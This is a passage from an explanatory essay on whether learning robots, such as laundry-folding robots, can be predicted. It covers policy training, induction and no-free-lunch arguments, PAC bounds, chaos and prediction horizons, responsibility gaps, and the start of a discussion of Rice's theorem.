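# Can Learning Robots Be Predicted, and When Will They Learn as Well as People?

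## How robots learn, and what it means to predict one

In robot learning, a machine acquires its behaviour from data and practice instead of from a program that specifies every movement. Older factory robots follow such a program, lifting the same part thousands of times in a cell where nothing else moves. This strict control of the surroundings lets engineers predict everything the machine does, as Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for a working group of the engineering association IEEE. Engineers have no such control over a home. In 2025 and 2026 several companies nevertheless put learning robots into homes, laundries and warehouses, which raises two questions: whether anyone can predict what these robots will do, and when they will learn physical work as well as people.

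A two-armed robot that folds laundry in a home is a good example for explaining both how robots learn and what it means to predict one. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* contrasts a car door, which keeps its shape when a machine grips it, with a towel, which stretches, wrinkles and flops over on itself.

### The policy and its loop

The core of a learning robot is its policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a laundry robot whose policy receives images from three cameras (one between the arms and one on each wrist), the current positions of the joints and grippers, and a written instruction. The policy outputs target joint positions fifty times a second. The arms move the shirt, the cameras capture new images, and the policy runs again. Policies usually compute a short stretch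 of movement at a time. In the folding experiments of *ALOE* (2026), each stretch is fifty steps long, but the robot carries out only five steps before it takes in new images and computes a new stretch.

One complete attempt, from the basket to the folded stack, is a rollout. Amin and colleagues write the probability of a whole rollout as a product, with *o* for an observation and *a* for an action:

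p(o₀) × π(a₀ | o₀) × p(o₁ | o₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | o₁) × p(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × …

The factors with π are the probabilities that the robot's policy chooses this movement, given these images, while the factors with p describe how likely the world is to respond to the movement by leaving the shirt looking like that. The builders have π on their computers and can run it as often as they like, but nobody has p. The formula is also a simplification, as Amin and colleagues concede, because it assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant, which is false when, for example, a sock is hidden under the shirt.

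### Three ways to learn a policy

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) to fold shirts while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded image is close to what the person did. This takes many demonstrations, and the *ALOE* experiments start from 150. *π*0.6* (2025), a plain-language account by Physical Intelligence, the company behind the laundry robot, explains a well-known weakness of this method, which is that small errors compound. If the gripper closes slightly to one side of the collar, the shirt hangs in a way that no demonstrator ever produced. The policy then has no good example to follow, so its next error is likely to be bigger, and the errors grow until the fold fails. It is therefore fairly easy to get a robot to succeed about half the time with imitation alone, but very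 hard to get it to succeed every time.

Part of the remedy is coaching, in which the robot runs its own policy, a teleoperator takes over when something goes wrong, and the recording of the correction goes into the training data. The new examples then come from situations the policy leads the robot into. *DeMaVLA* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and Tongji University, describes a folding model trained partly on such corrections.

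Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward or a penalty for the outcome. Amin and colleagues subtract one point for every time step and a large fixed number of points for a failed ending, so the fastest successful fold scores best. But a fold may fail because of a grasp made a minute earlier, and the score alone doesn't identify which movement caused the failure. So they train a second network, a value function, to estimate from the current images how many steps remain. If the estimate falls from 1,000 steps to 900 over fifty steps, the robot is fifty steps ahead of expectation, and the movements in between count as good. The policy then trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with a label on each movement. When the robot is in use, the engineers set the label to "positive".

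On T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each round of practice, the success rate passed 90% after one round, and a second round mainly made the robot faster. In a stricter test, the shirt started in a position that usually led to a fold with the collar facing down, and two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. Other teams write more detailed scoring rules, though these can penalise only misbehaviour that someone anticipated. The *ALOE* robot, for example, loses points for closing its gripper on nothing, grasping several layers of cloth, shaking the garment repeatedly and starting to fold before the garment lies flat.

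Most current systems start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements and has already been trained on a large amount of other data. Amin and colleagues took a model of about four billion parameters that had been trained on images and text, added a part of 860 million parameters that generates movements, and trained the whole on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and many kinds of robot. Fine-tuning continues the training on the task at hand. It uses imitation, reinforcement or both, so it is better seen as giving those methods a head start than as an alternative to them.

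Starting from an existing model reduces the number of demonstrations needed to teach a robot to fold clothes. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning one for this task with 6.5 hours of demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. Its success rate matched that of expert teleoperators who had folded shirts on another robot but were using these arms for the first time.

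### Frozen policies and continual learning

A frozen policy no longer changes once the robot is in use. For example, the American company Sunday reports in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) that its home robot Memo used one saved version of the network for every attempt in the evaluation, with no further training for any home or garment. In continual learning, by contrast, the robot keeps learning during use, so its policy keeps changing.

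Much of current practice lies in between. Amin and colleagues collect a batch of attempts, retrain, and send the robot out again, so the policy is frozen between updates. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that data from the start-up Weave's robots, which fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, were used to train a later model, and that this halved human interventions per load. The intervals between updates may shrink, since in March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method for fast reinforcement learning on the robot itself with a few hours of data. *VLRLA* (2026) concerns a borderline case, adaptation during use through in-context reinforcement learning. The network's parameters generally stay fixed in such methods, so it is correct to call the policy frozen, but it is also rather misleading, because the input includes a record of recent attempts and the robot's behaviour changes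 with it.

### Four things one may want to predict

Whether a robot is "predictable" depends on what one wants to know about it, and at least four different things go under that name.

The hardest thing to predict is a robot's exact movements. A laundry robot that takes 200 seconds to complete a fold, at fifty commands a second, needs 10,000 commands. Its two arms each have six joints and a gripper, so each command contains fourteen numbers. No one can write these numbers down beforehand, and hardly any owner would want them.

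It is more useful to predict the outcome of one attempt, such as whether a particular shirt will end up folded. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, describes a system whose network forecasts its own success as it works and uses the forecast to detect failures. The system won the simulation round of a garment-folding competition against 61 other teams and came second in the final with real robots. Larchenko calls the report an engineering case study, with little formal testing of the separate parts, so the competition results don't show how accurate the forecasts are. The system also makes these forecasts during the attempt, when a problem such as a twisted sleeve may already be visible, which is easier than forecasting while the shirt is still in the basket.

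The failure rate over many attempts can also be predicted. Sunday counted 785 attempts in unfamiliar homes, of which 778 (99.1%) succeeded. The seven failures were three T-shirts, two pairs of leggings, a pair of pants and a blouse. Nobody could have named those seven in advance, but someone with a thousand similar garments in similar rooms can reasonably expect about nine failures. Sunday graded the attempts itself, though with two annotators per attempt and criteria fixed beforehand, and left out socks and underwear. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), a news report on Memo's first stay with customers, puts the share of working time without remote control at 99.8%, across 1,860 garments in 20 homes, but this doesn't measure how many folds succeeded.

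The last target is whether the robot ever leaves a set of permitted states, for example those in which the gripper is above the table and the arm moves below a certain speed. Leahy and colleagues give two example requirements for driving. Having fewer than one accident per million hours is a rate, whereas stopping at least ten feet from any pedestrian is a boundary that a single violation breaks.

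Engineers can keep a robot within a boundary even when they can't predict its movements. Weave's Isaac 0, a laundry robot on a fixed base, works within a space of six feet by five, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. In a robot like this, a small conventional program between the policy and the motors could cap the speed of every command and block any command that would carry a gripper past the edge of the table. Given the same shirt twice, the robot might start with the left sleeve the first time, and the second time smooth the collar, drop a corner and pick it up again. No engineer could have predicted either sequence, but the grippers would stay above the table both times because the program works the same way whatever the policy outputs. Engineers can rely on this without understanding the network, as long as they can trust the program, the joint sensors and the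 brakes. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof about a model of the system, applies best to parts like these.

However, this assurance is narrow. A gripper that never leaves the table can still tear a blouse or close on the fingers of a child who reaches into the pile. A robot that never moves also stays within every such boundary, but it doesn't fold any clothes.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

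Some of a robot's unpredictability comes from chance. The policy of Amin and colleagues produces each stretch of movement by starting from random noise and refining it, so the same image can lead to different movements. They make use of this variation because it is one way the robot finds better solutions during practice. Chance also affects the objects the robot handles. A shirt dropped twice from the same height does not land in the same heap. Chance makes forecasts of individual movements unreliable but has little effect on forecasts of a failure rate, just as we know how often a die lands on six even though we can't predict a single throw.

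Ignorance of the environment is a separate source of uncertainty. Leahy and colleagues call uncertainty due to limited knowledge "epistemic" and stress the "unknown unknowns" that no designer thought to put into a model. For a laundry robot, these might include a glass table, a sequined dress or a cat asleep in the basket. The robot's behaviour need not be random. It might do the same thing with every cat, but no one has tested it. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, adds that the machine itself is also part of the problem. In machine learning, the designer picks a family of models and an algorithm sets the details, so even the designer cannot fully tell why the system produces one solution rather than another. Schiaffonati concludes that predicting behaviour in new settings is almost impossible without experiments there.

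Sunday's engineers write that their model often surprises them, for instance by recovering clothes that have fallen to the floor, which nobody had explicitly told it to do. The surprise was pleasant, but it shows how little they could predict from the model's training. We learn from trials only about the conditions they cover. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models*, for example, tested rearranged scenes but kept the objects from training, so we learn little from its tests about a new wardrobe. Whether any number of past successes can justify confidence about the next home is the philosophical problem of induction.

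The remaining source of unpredictability is further learning. Leahy and colleagues warn that a system that learns from experience may weaken or invalidate the checks engineers made before it went into use, and they would like such a system to alert its users when this happens. Performance can also get worse before it improves. When Amin and colleagues trained their robot to assemble cardboard boxes, the number it assembled successfully per hour fell after one round of practice, then rose to about double the original figure after another. A prediction based on the original figure would have been too high after the first round and far too low after the second. Freezing the policy prevents these changes, but the robot then repeats its mistakes until the next update.

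### Why the second question depends on the first

A common-sense standard for human-level robot learning is that a robot picks up a new physical task from about as much instruction and practice as a person needs, and then does it about as reliably. Judging that reliability means predicting the robot's failures. A person can be left alone to fold laundry, but a robot often needs someone to supervise it, if only remotely. When Weave offered the Isaac 0 for pre-order, it planned for remote staff to look through the robot's cameras and step in with corrections lasting five to ten seconds. According to Popular Science, a robot by the French start-up Gobano folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. A slower machine can still pay off because it can run day and night, but only if the laundry can be confident that it works unsupervised.

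How much confidence is enough depends on the job. At Sunday's rate, a household that folds forty garments a week would have one failed fold about every three weeks. That rate is tolerable for folding laundry but would not be for carrying pans of hot oil. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots doing ten household tasks from a public challenge, such as peeling an orange. Understanding AI (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks.

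When robots will match people depends on their speed, price and range of tasks as well as their predictability. Predictability matters because a robot whose behaviour nobody can vouch for needs a person to watch it, and that person is still doing part of the job.

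## The argument that experience cannot guarantee what a robot will do

A household could leave a laundry robot alone if the manual guaranteed how it would behave under normal operating conditions. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, argue that the makers of a learning robot may be unable to give that guarantee. A robot that learns from examples succeeds only if certain background assumptions are true, and these assumptions are conjectures. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, apply the same reasoning to personal robots and conclude that this uncertainty limits how well people can predict and control them.

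### Why learning needs assumptions

In *Machine Learning from Examples*, Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005) use the example of a small mobile robot to show where such assumptions come in. The robot has to reach a goal among obstacles. It blends three behaviours (heading for the goal, avoiding obstacles and wandering at random) and learns by adjusting five numbers that control the blend. Its designers described it as learning while "assuming no knowledge of the world".

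Suppose the robot stops getting closer to its goal and senses obstacles nearby. Under one learning rule, "ballooning", it starts to keep further from obstacles and wander more, which eventually takes it around a solid cluster. Under another rule, "squeezing", it starts to move closer to obstacles and look for a gap. Squeezing works where obstacles are evenly spaced with narrow gaps between them. A ballooning robot gets stuck there because all the free space is within the distance it keeps from obstacles. So two robots can learn opposite lessons from the same experience. Which lesson is right depends on how the obstacles are arranged, which the designers have to guess before the learning starts.

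Datteri and colleagues make the point precise by defining inductive bias. A learning method's inductive bias is a smallest set of assumptions that, together with the training data and a description of the new case, logically implies the method's answer. Under this definition, a learning machine deduces its predictions, so if a prediction is wrong, the assumptions or the data were wrong.

The whole argument then has six steps:

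1. Engineers train a robot on a finite number of examples, but in use it meets situations that are not among them.
2. Many different rules agree on all the examples and disagree about the new situations.
3. The learning method therefore needs assumptions that the examples don't supply, about which rules to consider, which of them to prefer, and whether the examples are representative of the conditions of use.
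4. These are claims about the world, so logic alone cannot prove them.
5. Past successes support them only if future conditions resemble past ones, which is another assumption about the world.
6. Any guarantee of the robot's behaviour is therefore conditional on assumptions that nobody can guarantee.

The point about past successes is David Hume's problem of induction, from the eighteenth century. Testing does not solve it. Engineers normally try out a trained system on examples it has not seen, and a good result is evidence that it will do well elsewhere. But Marino and Tamburrini point out that a rule can happen to fit both the training and the test examples and still do poorly on the rest, a problem known as overfitting. In one experiment they cite, overfitting lowered the accuracy of decision trees, an older learning method, by 10 to 25% on most of five tasks. Engineers can hold back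 a third set of examples to catch this, but then they assume that this set is representative.

Marino and Tamburrini write about predicting what a robot will do, but their premises concern whether the learned behaviour will be right. A frozen policy is a fixed function, so anyone with a copy can compute its output for a given image and a given draw of random noise. We need induction to predict which images the robot will meet and whether its movements will suit them. The argument therefore applies to forecasts of outcomes and failure rates, and is much weaker against a speed limit that a conventional program enforces. It does not rely on chaos or Rice's theorem (a limit on what any program can work out about other programs), and objections to prediction based on either would need separate arguments.

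### No free lunch

The claim that examples don't settle new cases has a mathematical form, the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists Wolpert and Schaffer derived in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal, but the same reasoning applies to laundry. Suppose garments come in eight kinds, depending on whether they are thick, dark and buttoned, and the right place to grip each kind is either the collar or the hem. The robot has learned the right answer for six kinds, which leaves four possible combinations of right answers for the other two. Whatever it does with those two, it is right about both in one of the four cases, about one in two cases, and about neither in the last. Averaged over the four cases, every method does as well as a coin toss, even one that always does the opposite of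 what the examples suggest.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the rules that fit a given set of examples. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit, and at any unseen input an equal share of them gives each of the k outputs. In their illustration, there are 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, and the three examples send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit. One of them takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which sends 0 to 9, although most people would guess that 0 goes to 0.

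Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't justify a preference for simple rules, because the theorem also applies one level up. If we treat every task ever learned as a single example, and the next task as the unseen case, the count is the same. A record of successful learning, whether a robot company's or biological evolution's, therefore can't by itself justify expecting the same method to work on the next task. They propose favouring rules that are short to state given everything one already knows. They prove that this is the best one can do without extra information about the data, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

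These theorems show less about real robots than their slogan, "all learning algorithms are equivalent", suggests. The averaging gives every logically possible world the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since each new answer is then a coin toss however many examples came before. Nobody has given a good reason for weighting worlds this way. A weaker claim holds without the averaging: every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

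Sterkenburg and Grünwald also make Hume's problem somewhat less troubling. Drawing on the philosophers Sober and Okasha, they argue that each induction depends on a local assumption, rather than all of them depending on the assumption that nature is uniform. For a robot in a hotel laundry, the local assumption might be that next month's sheets will come from the same supplier. The laundry can at least check this by phoning the supplier, though the assumption still needs support, as does whatever supports it, so the sceptic can keep asking for justification.

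### What a guarantee looks like

Once engineers accept some assumptions, they can calculate how many examples a guarantee requires. The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Suppose that a robot chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, that one of these rules is correct, and that the examples are independent draws from the same conditions in which the robot will work. The robot may pick any rule that fits all m examples. A sufficient number of examples is then

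m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules, ε is the error rate we are willing to tolerate, and δ is the risk we accept of ending up with a worse rule than that.

A rule that errs more often than ε agrees with one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

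For example, if a rule consists of twenty yes-or-no settings, then |H| = 2²⁰, or about a million. Suppose we tolerate an error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and a 5% risk of a worse rule (δ = 0.05). The two logarithms are 13.86 and 3.00, which add up to 16.86, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 1,686 examples. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% raises the number only to 2,078, but cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% requires ten times as many examples.

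This looks like the sentence that was missing from the manual, but a robot violates all three assumptions.

The examples are not independent. A laundry robot that records fifty images a second collects 1,686 of them in 34 seconds, all showing the same shirt in nearly the same position.

The formula covers only the conditions the examples came from, and conditions change. If a robot learns in ten homes and then moves to an eleventh, the 1% figure doesn't apply there. How much worse the robot does in the new home has to be measured.

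The set may also lack a correct rule. Marino and Tamburrini ask what the correct rule for recognising tigers in photographs would even be, and one could ask the same about recognising a neatly folded shirt.

Theorists can do without the correct rule, but at a price. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, presents a bound that still needs independent examples but works for any set of rules:

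true error ≤ observed error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and P is the weight that engineers give to the chosen rule before they see the data. If each of the million rules in the example gets the same weight, 1,686 examples show only that the true error is at most 7 percentage points above the observed one. Narrowing that gap to 1 point takes about 84,300 examples, fifty times as many.

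For a policy with 4.9 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the first formula would require more than five trillion examples, because the network can take so many forms. Wilson gives simpler rules more weight, measuring simplicity by how small a file the trained network compresses into. This has produced informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. However, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weighting, which depends on the problem. The choice of weighting therefore brings back an assumption about the world.

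Marino and Tamburrini raise another objection that would apply even if every assumption held. Limiting how often a robot errs does not limit how badly it errs. In the one fold in a hundred that goes wrong, the robot may leave a sleeve crooked or close its gripper on someone's hand. Engineers can partly answer this by counting only injuries as errors, but then the tolerable rate is far lower than 1%, and the number of examples needed rises in proportion.

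### Bridges, drugs and people

The strongest reply is that this argument applies to everything, not just robots. An engineer who certifies a bridge assumes that future winds will resemble those in the records. A regulator approves a drug after trials on thousands of patients but cannot deduce how the next patient will react. Matthias notes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that societies have developed examinations because we can't look inside people's heads either. We still accept guarantees for bridges, drugs and pilots. These guarantees are conditional and usually probabilistic, and no other kind has ever been available for anything in the physical world.

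This reply succeeds against the general form of the argument. If "guarantee" means a proof that uses no facts about the world, then nothing has one, and robots are no worse off than anything else. Marino and Tamburrini come close to granting this, since they consider the problem about as hard as justifying the inferences of human learners and scientists.

A probabilistic guarantee needs a probability, though. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) contrasts a fair die with general-purpose AI systems. We know the die's possible outcomes and their chances, but we may be unable to list all the uses of a general-purpose system, or to estimate the probability of each mishap before the system is in wide use. The paper's main example is language models, but a robot that accepts any written instruction is in a similar position, while a robot on a fixed base that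 only folds laundry is closer to the die.

### What is different about a robot that learns

The comparison with bridges and drugs fails in two ways. First, a robot's actions change the data it later receives. One patient's pill does not affect the next patient in the trial, but a robot that drops a sleeve then has to deal with the dropped sleeve.

Suppose engineers have established the 1% error rate on recordings of human demonstrators. A 200-second fold takes 10,000 commands. If the robot makes a new decision every five commands, it makes 2,000 decisions, and about twenty of them are wrong. Most of these errors may be harmless, but any of them can set off the compounding errors of imitation learning, and the 1% rate does not apply to the unfamiliar images that follow.

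Engineers can deal with much of this by counting each whole rollout, instead of each image, as an example. Each example then includes the consequences of the robot's actions, and attempts on different garments in different homes are close to independent. The formula also becomes easier to satisfy, because a finished, frozen policy is a single rule (|H| = 1). For a 1% error rate and a 5% risk, it requires 300 folds in a row without a failure, or about 17 hours of folding. The robot's influence on its own data is therefore a reason to test the robot itself, not a major barrier to prediction, although the result covers only homes and garments like those in the test.

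The more serious difference is that a drug's formula stays the same after approval, while a robot that continues to learn changes its policy. Matthias describes an office lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Such a system keeps training while in use, and nobody can fully check what its network has learned because the network is always changing. The lift learns by trial and error, so even a proof that it will eventually reach its best performance would not rule out errors along the way.

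The laundry robot's 300 flawless folds are evidence about the policy that produced them. If the robot keeps learning overnight, how well those folds predict its later performance depends on how much the policy has changed. People also keep learning after their exams, but we have long experience of how people change.

Owners can avoid the problem by freezing the policy. Matthias thought this would rarely be an option, because useful machines in changing surroundings would have to learn on the job. Sunday's home robot folded clothes in unfamiliar homes with a frozen policy, which is evidence against so strong a claim. A robot with a frozen policy repeats its mistakes, but the option to freeze means that owners can largely choose whether to accept this part of a robot's unpredictability.

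### Prediction through experiment

Trials may provide the prediction if theory can't. Schiaffonati develops this idea for rescue robots that search a building for victims after a gas leak. In one configuration the robots have long-range sensors but move slowly, and in the other they have short-range sensors but move fast. Rescuers can't use any existing theory to predict which configuration will do better. Simulation helps only to a degree, because it is often unclear why its results should hold in a real building.

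Schiaffonati therefore proposes "explorative experiments". The designers gradually introduce the robot into its intended surroundings, measure how well it performs its function (for instance, how many victims it locates in a given time), and revise the design. They have no theory to test, and they cannot control all the conditions as they would in a laboratory. The robots would first search small buildings without victims, and later larger ones with people inside. A human operator would monitor them throughout and could stop them with a large red button.

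This reverses the usual order, in which prediction comes before use. It doesn't solve the problem of induction, because each larger building is a new condition, and Schiaffonati gives no rule for how many successful searches justify the next step. But small steps require only modest assumptions, and they reveal errors while their consequences are still small. Schiaffonati acknowledges a weakness, which is that the people who test a robot are often the people who designed it.

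### The responsibility gap

Matthias draws a moral conclusion from unpredictability. An operating manual normally specifies what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over the machine and therefore responsibility for it. But a robot pet might learn to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then run into a small child. If neither the manufacturer nor the parents foresaw the galloping, and people are responsible only for what they can control, nobody is responsible for the injury. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap and expects it to widen as learning machines spread. He thinks statistics don't close the gap, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that any particular lift won't make an error.

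Marino and Tamburrini accept the unpredictability but reject the conclusion. They argue that control may be necessary for moral blame, but the law has long assigned liability without it. Parents can be liable for damage their children cause, and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Producers can be liable on the principle that whoever takes the profits also bears the costs. A society must still decide which kinds of damage it will tolerate and who pays compensation. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) also turned to the law, proposing five criteria for purely legal responsibility.

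Marino and Tamburrini are more convincing than Matthias on compensation, but they leave his argument about blame largely intact. Even for blame, the gap is probably smaller than the example of the galloping pet suggests. A manufacturer that lets a robot change its gait in a family home can foresee that the robot might knock over a child without foreseeing the gallop, and it could limit the robot's speed for that reason. Compensation requires even less foresight, because an insurer that covers ten thousand such robots has to know roughly how many injuries to expect in a year, but not which robot will cause them.

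## Whether chaos and undecidability rule out prediction

The argument from induction still allows conditional guarantees, but two other arguments seem to leave less room for them. The argument from chaos is that differences too small to measure grow until they change what the robot does. The argument from undecidability is that no program can work out what every other program will do.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

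The argument from chaos comes from an essay in the Fall Symposium papers on mobile robots published by AAAI (1992), an association of artificial intelligence researchers. The essay argues that real robots tend to behave chaotically, which means that very small differences at the start can lead to large differences later. An unengineered environment such as a home is full of small variations that no model includes. Because the effects of these variations grow, the essay concludes that no formal theory of robots in such places can have strong predictive power. It was meant to provoke debate, and it invited readers to refute it with a theory whose predictions survive controlled experiments.

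The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast small differences grow. Take two runs of the same robot that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, and let δ(t) be the distance between them after t seconds. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the standard definition of the largest exponent:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀)

If λ is negative, the two runs converge. If λ is positive, they separate exponentially. The system is then chaotic if its motion also stays within a limited region.

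The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no longer accurate enough to use. For small differences, δ(t) is roughly δ₀e^(λt). The forecast fails at the time T when this difference reaches the largest error we can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose λ is 1 per second and we can tolerate an error of 10 cm in the gripper's position. If we know its starting position to within 1 mm, then Δ/δ₀ is 100 and the horizon is 4.6 seconds. If we know it to within a micrometre, the ratio is 100,000 and the horizon is 11.5 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only 6.9 seconds. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) makes the same point about unpredictable systems in general. A laundry robot can take 200 seconds to fold a shirt, but to forecast even one minute we would have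 to know the starting position to about 10⁻²⁷ metres, roughly a trillionth of the width of an atomic nucleus.

The formula treats errors as growing at a steady rate, but the rate often varies. *Local optimal prediction exploiting strangeness* describes a standard example of chaos, the Lorenz system, in which errors double within one unit of time from some starting points but take two or more units from others. A forecaster who knows in which states errors grow quickly can do better than the formula suggests. For a laundry robot, errors probably grow more slowly when it carries a shirt through the air than when it pinches a single layer of cloth.

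### Measurements on robots and learned policies

Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, measured the exponent on a real robot. The small wheeled robot drove around a square arena while an overhead camera recorded its position four times a second. When the robot followed the walls, λ was about 0.1 per second. When it moved like a billiard ball, crossing the arena and turning away from obstacles, λ was about 0.3 per second. With an initial error of 1 mm and a tolerated error of 10 cm, these exponents give prediction horizons of about 46 seconds for wall following and 15 seconds for the billiard-ball movement.

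They then placed an obstacle in the centre of the arena, and later off-centre, but the billiard-ball exponent stayed at about 0.3. So the task affected predictability much more than the surroundings did. This is some evidence against the AAAI essay, which attributed unpredictability to the environment. Engineers can therefore influence the horizon, since they choose the robot's program but often can't choose the room. However, three versions of one bare arena are a narrow test. Some of the measured divergence may also be ordinary noise, since Nehmzow and Walker would expect an exponent close to zero for wall following under ideal conditions.

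*The bio-inspired chaotic robot* reports that other experimenters have found positive exponents in the paths of mobile robots. It also describes a wheeled robot whose designers made it chaotic on purpose, because it then covered a work space better than a robot that drove at random. The designers could predict that the robot would cover the space even though nobody could predict its path for long.

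For learned policies, most measurements come from simulation. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained policies with three reinforcement learning methods on seven tasks. Two of the methods produced negative exponents in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but all three produced positive exponents in walking and running. In one walking task, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees led to very different motion after about 50 simulation steps. The exponent was zero without any control, so the nonzero exponents came from the policies.

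In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) later traced part of this chaos to the reward. The usual reward for a walking humanoid depends only on its speed and on the height and angle of its torso, so training does little to constrain the rest of its motion. They ran a trained policy from 128 starting positions, picked the run with the highest reward, and retrained the policy to stay close to that run in every dimension they could observe. With one learning algorithm (SAC), the exponent for humanoid walking fell from 0.19 to 0.0034, while the reward on the original task rose slightly.

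By the formula, this makes the horizon 56 times as long, which no realistic improvement in the sensors could do. The method is less reliable than Young and Pugeault suggest, though. They report a roughly tenfold reduction in the exponent for both algorithms they tried, but their own figures for the other one (PPO) show a threefold reduction at best, and an increase in one walking task.

### What feedback can correct

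A robot can reach a predictable end by an unpredictable path because it keeps looking and correcting. Suppose again that an error δ grows at a rate of 1 per second if left alone, but that a controller pushes back with three times that strength. The error then changes at the rate δ − 3δ = −2δ, so it shrinks as e^(−2t), and a deviation of 10 cm falls to 1 mm after 2.3 seconds. Every small disturbance changes the path but not the end state. In the same way, a robot that keeps smoothing a shirt until its cameras show it is flat can start from thousands of different heaps.

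Training can produce this kind of stability. Young and Pugeault found negative exponents mainly in tasks that reward the policy for holding a fixed position. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied policies with an internal memory in mazes and video games. Once such a policy had worked out its task, it settled into a repeating cycle and returned to it after the researchers disturbed its surroundings or its memory. Untrained networks diverged in the same test.

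Experiments with simulated robot arms give less support to the reply that feedback keeps errors from growing. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested how errors spread in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal altered a single movement by about the size of a policy's typical error and tracked the deviation for up to 24 steps. The robot either carried out the rest of its planned movements or followed a new plan from the policy at every step. In most states, the change in the deviation was too small or too uncertain to classify as growth or shrinkage. Clear shrinkage was rare, and replanning rarely turned growth into shrinkage.

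Errors often grew only modestly. When Goyal replayed human demonstrations of moving a can, the median growth rate was 0.009 per step, or about 24% over 24 steps. Errors also tended to grow fastest at first, so short measurements can greatly exaggerate long-run growth.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why feedback may fail. Errors in imitation learning can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator and the physical system are both well behaved. More elaborate policies reduce the problem, but if the physical system is unstable, no method that learns from fixed recordings alone can avoid it. A robot therefore needs both cameras to detect its errors and a policy that has learned to correct them. Goyal recommends training on deliberately disturbed movements. Coaching and reinforcement learning also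 give a robot practice in recovering.

However, feedback can't undo an irreversible accident, such as a torn seam. If a tiny difference decides whether such an accident happens, chaos also limits forecasts of a single attempt. In Young and Pugeault's walking tasks, a tiny change at the start sometimes altered the total reward considerably. They illustrate the danger with a simulated humanoid that falls over.

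Chaos is much less of a problem for forecasts of many attempts. Gat (1995), in *Towards principled experimental study of autonomous mobile robots*, ran repeatable experiments on real robots and found that a simulation accurately predicted the statistics of their behaviour. The times and distances followed an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve, so very long runs were fairly common. If the average run takes three minutes, for example, about 5% of runs take more than nine. This partly answers the AAAI essay because experiments confirmed the prediction, although it covered distributions and not individual paths.

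### Rice's theorem

Undecidability would be a problem for prediction even without chaos or noise. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Rice's theorem as one of the known limits on predicting what software does. The theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others don't. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

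The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. We could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. If it would, D runs forever, and if it wouldn't, D stops. When given its own code, D would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

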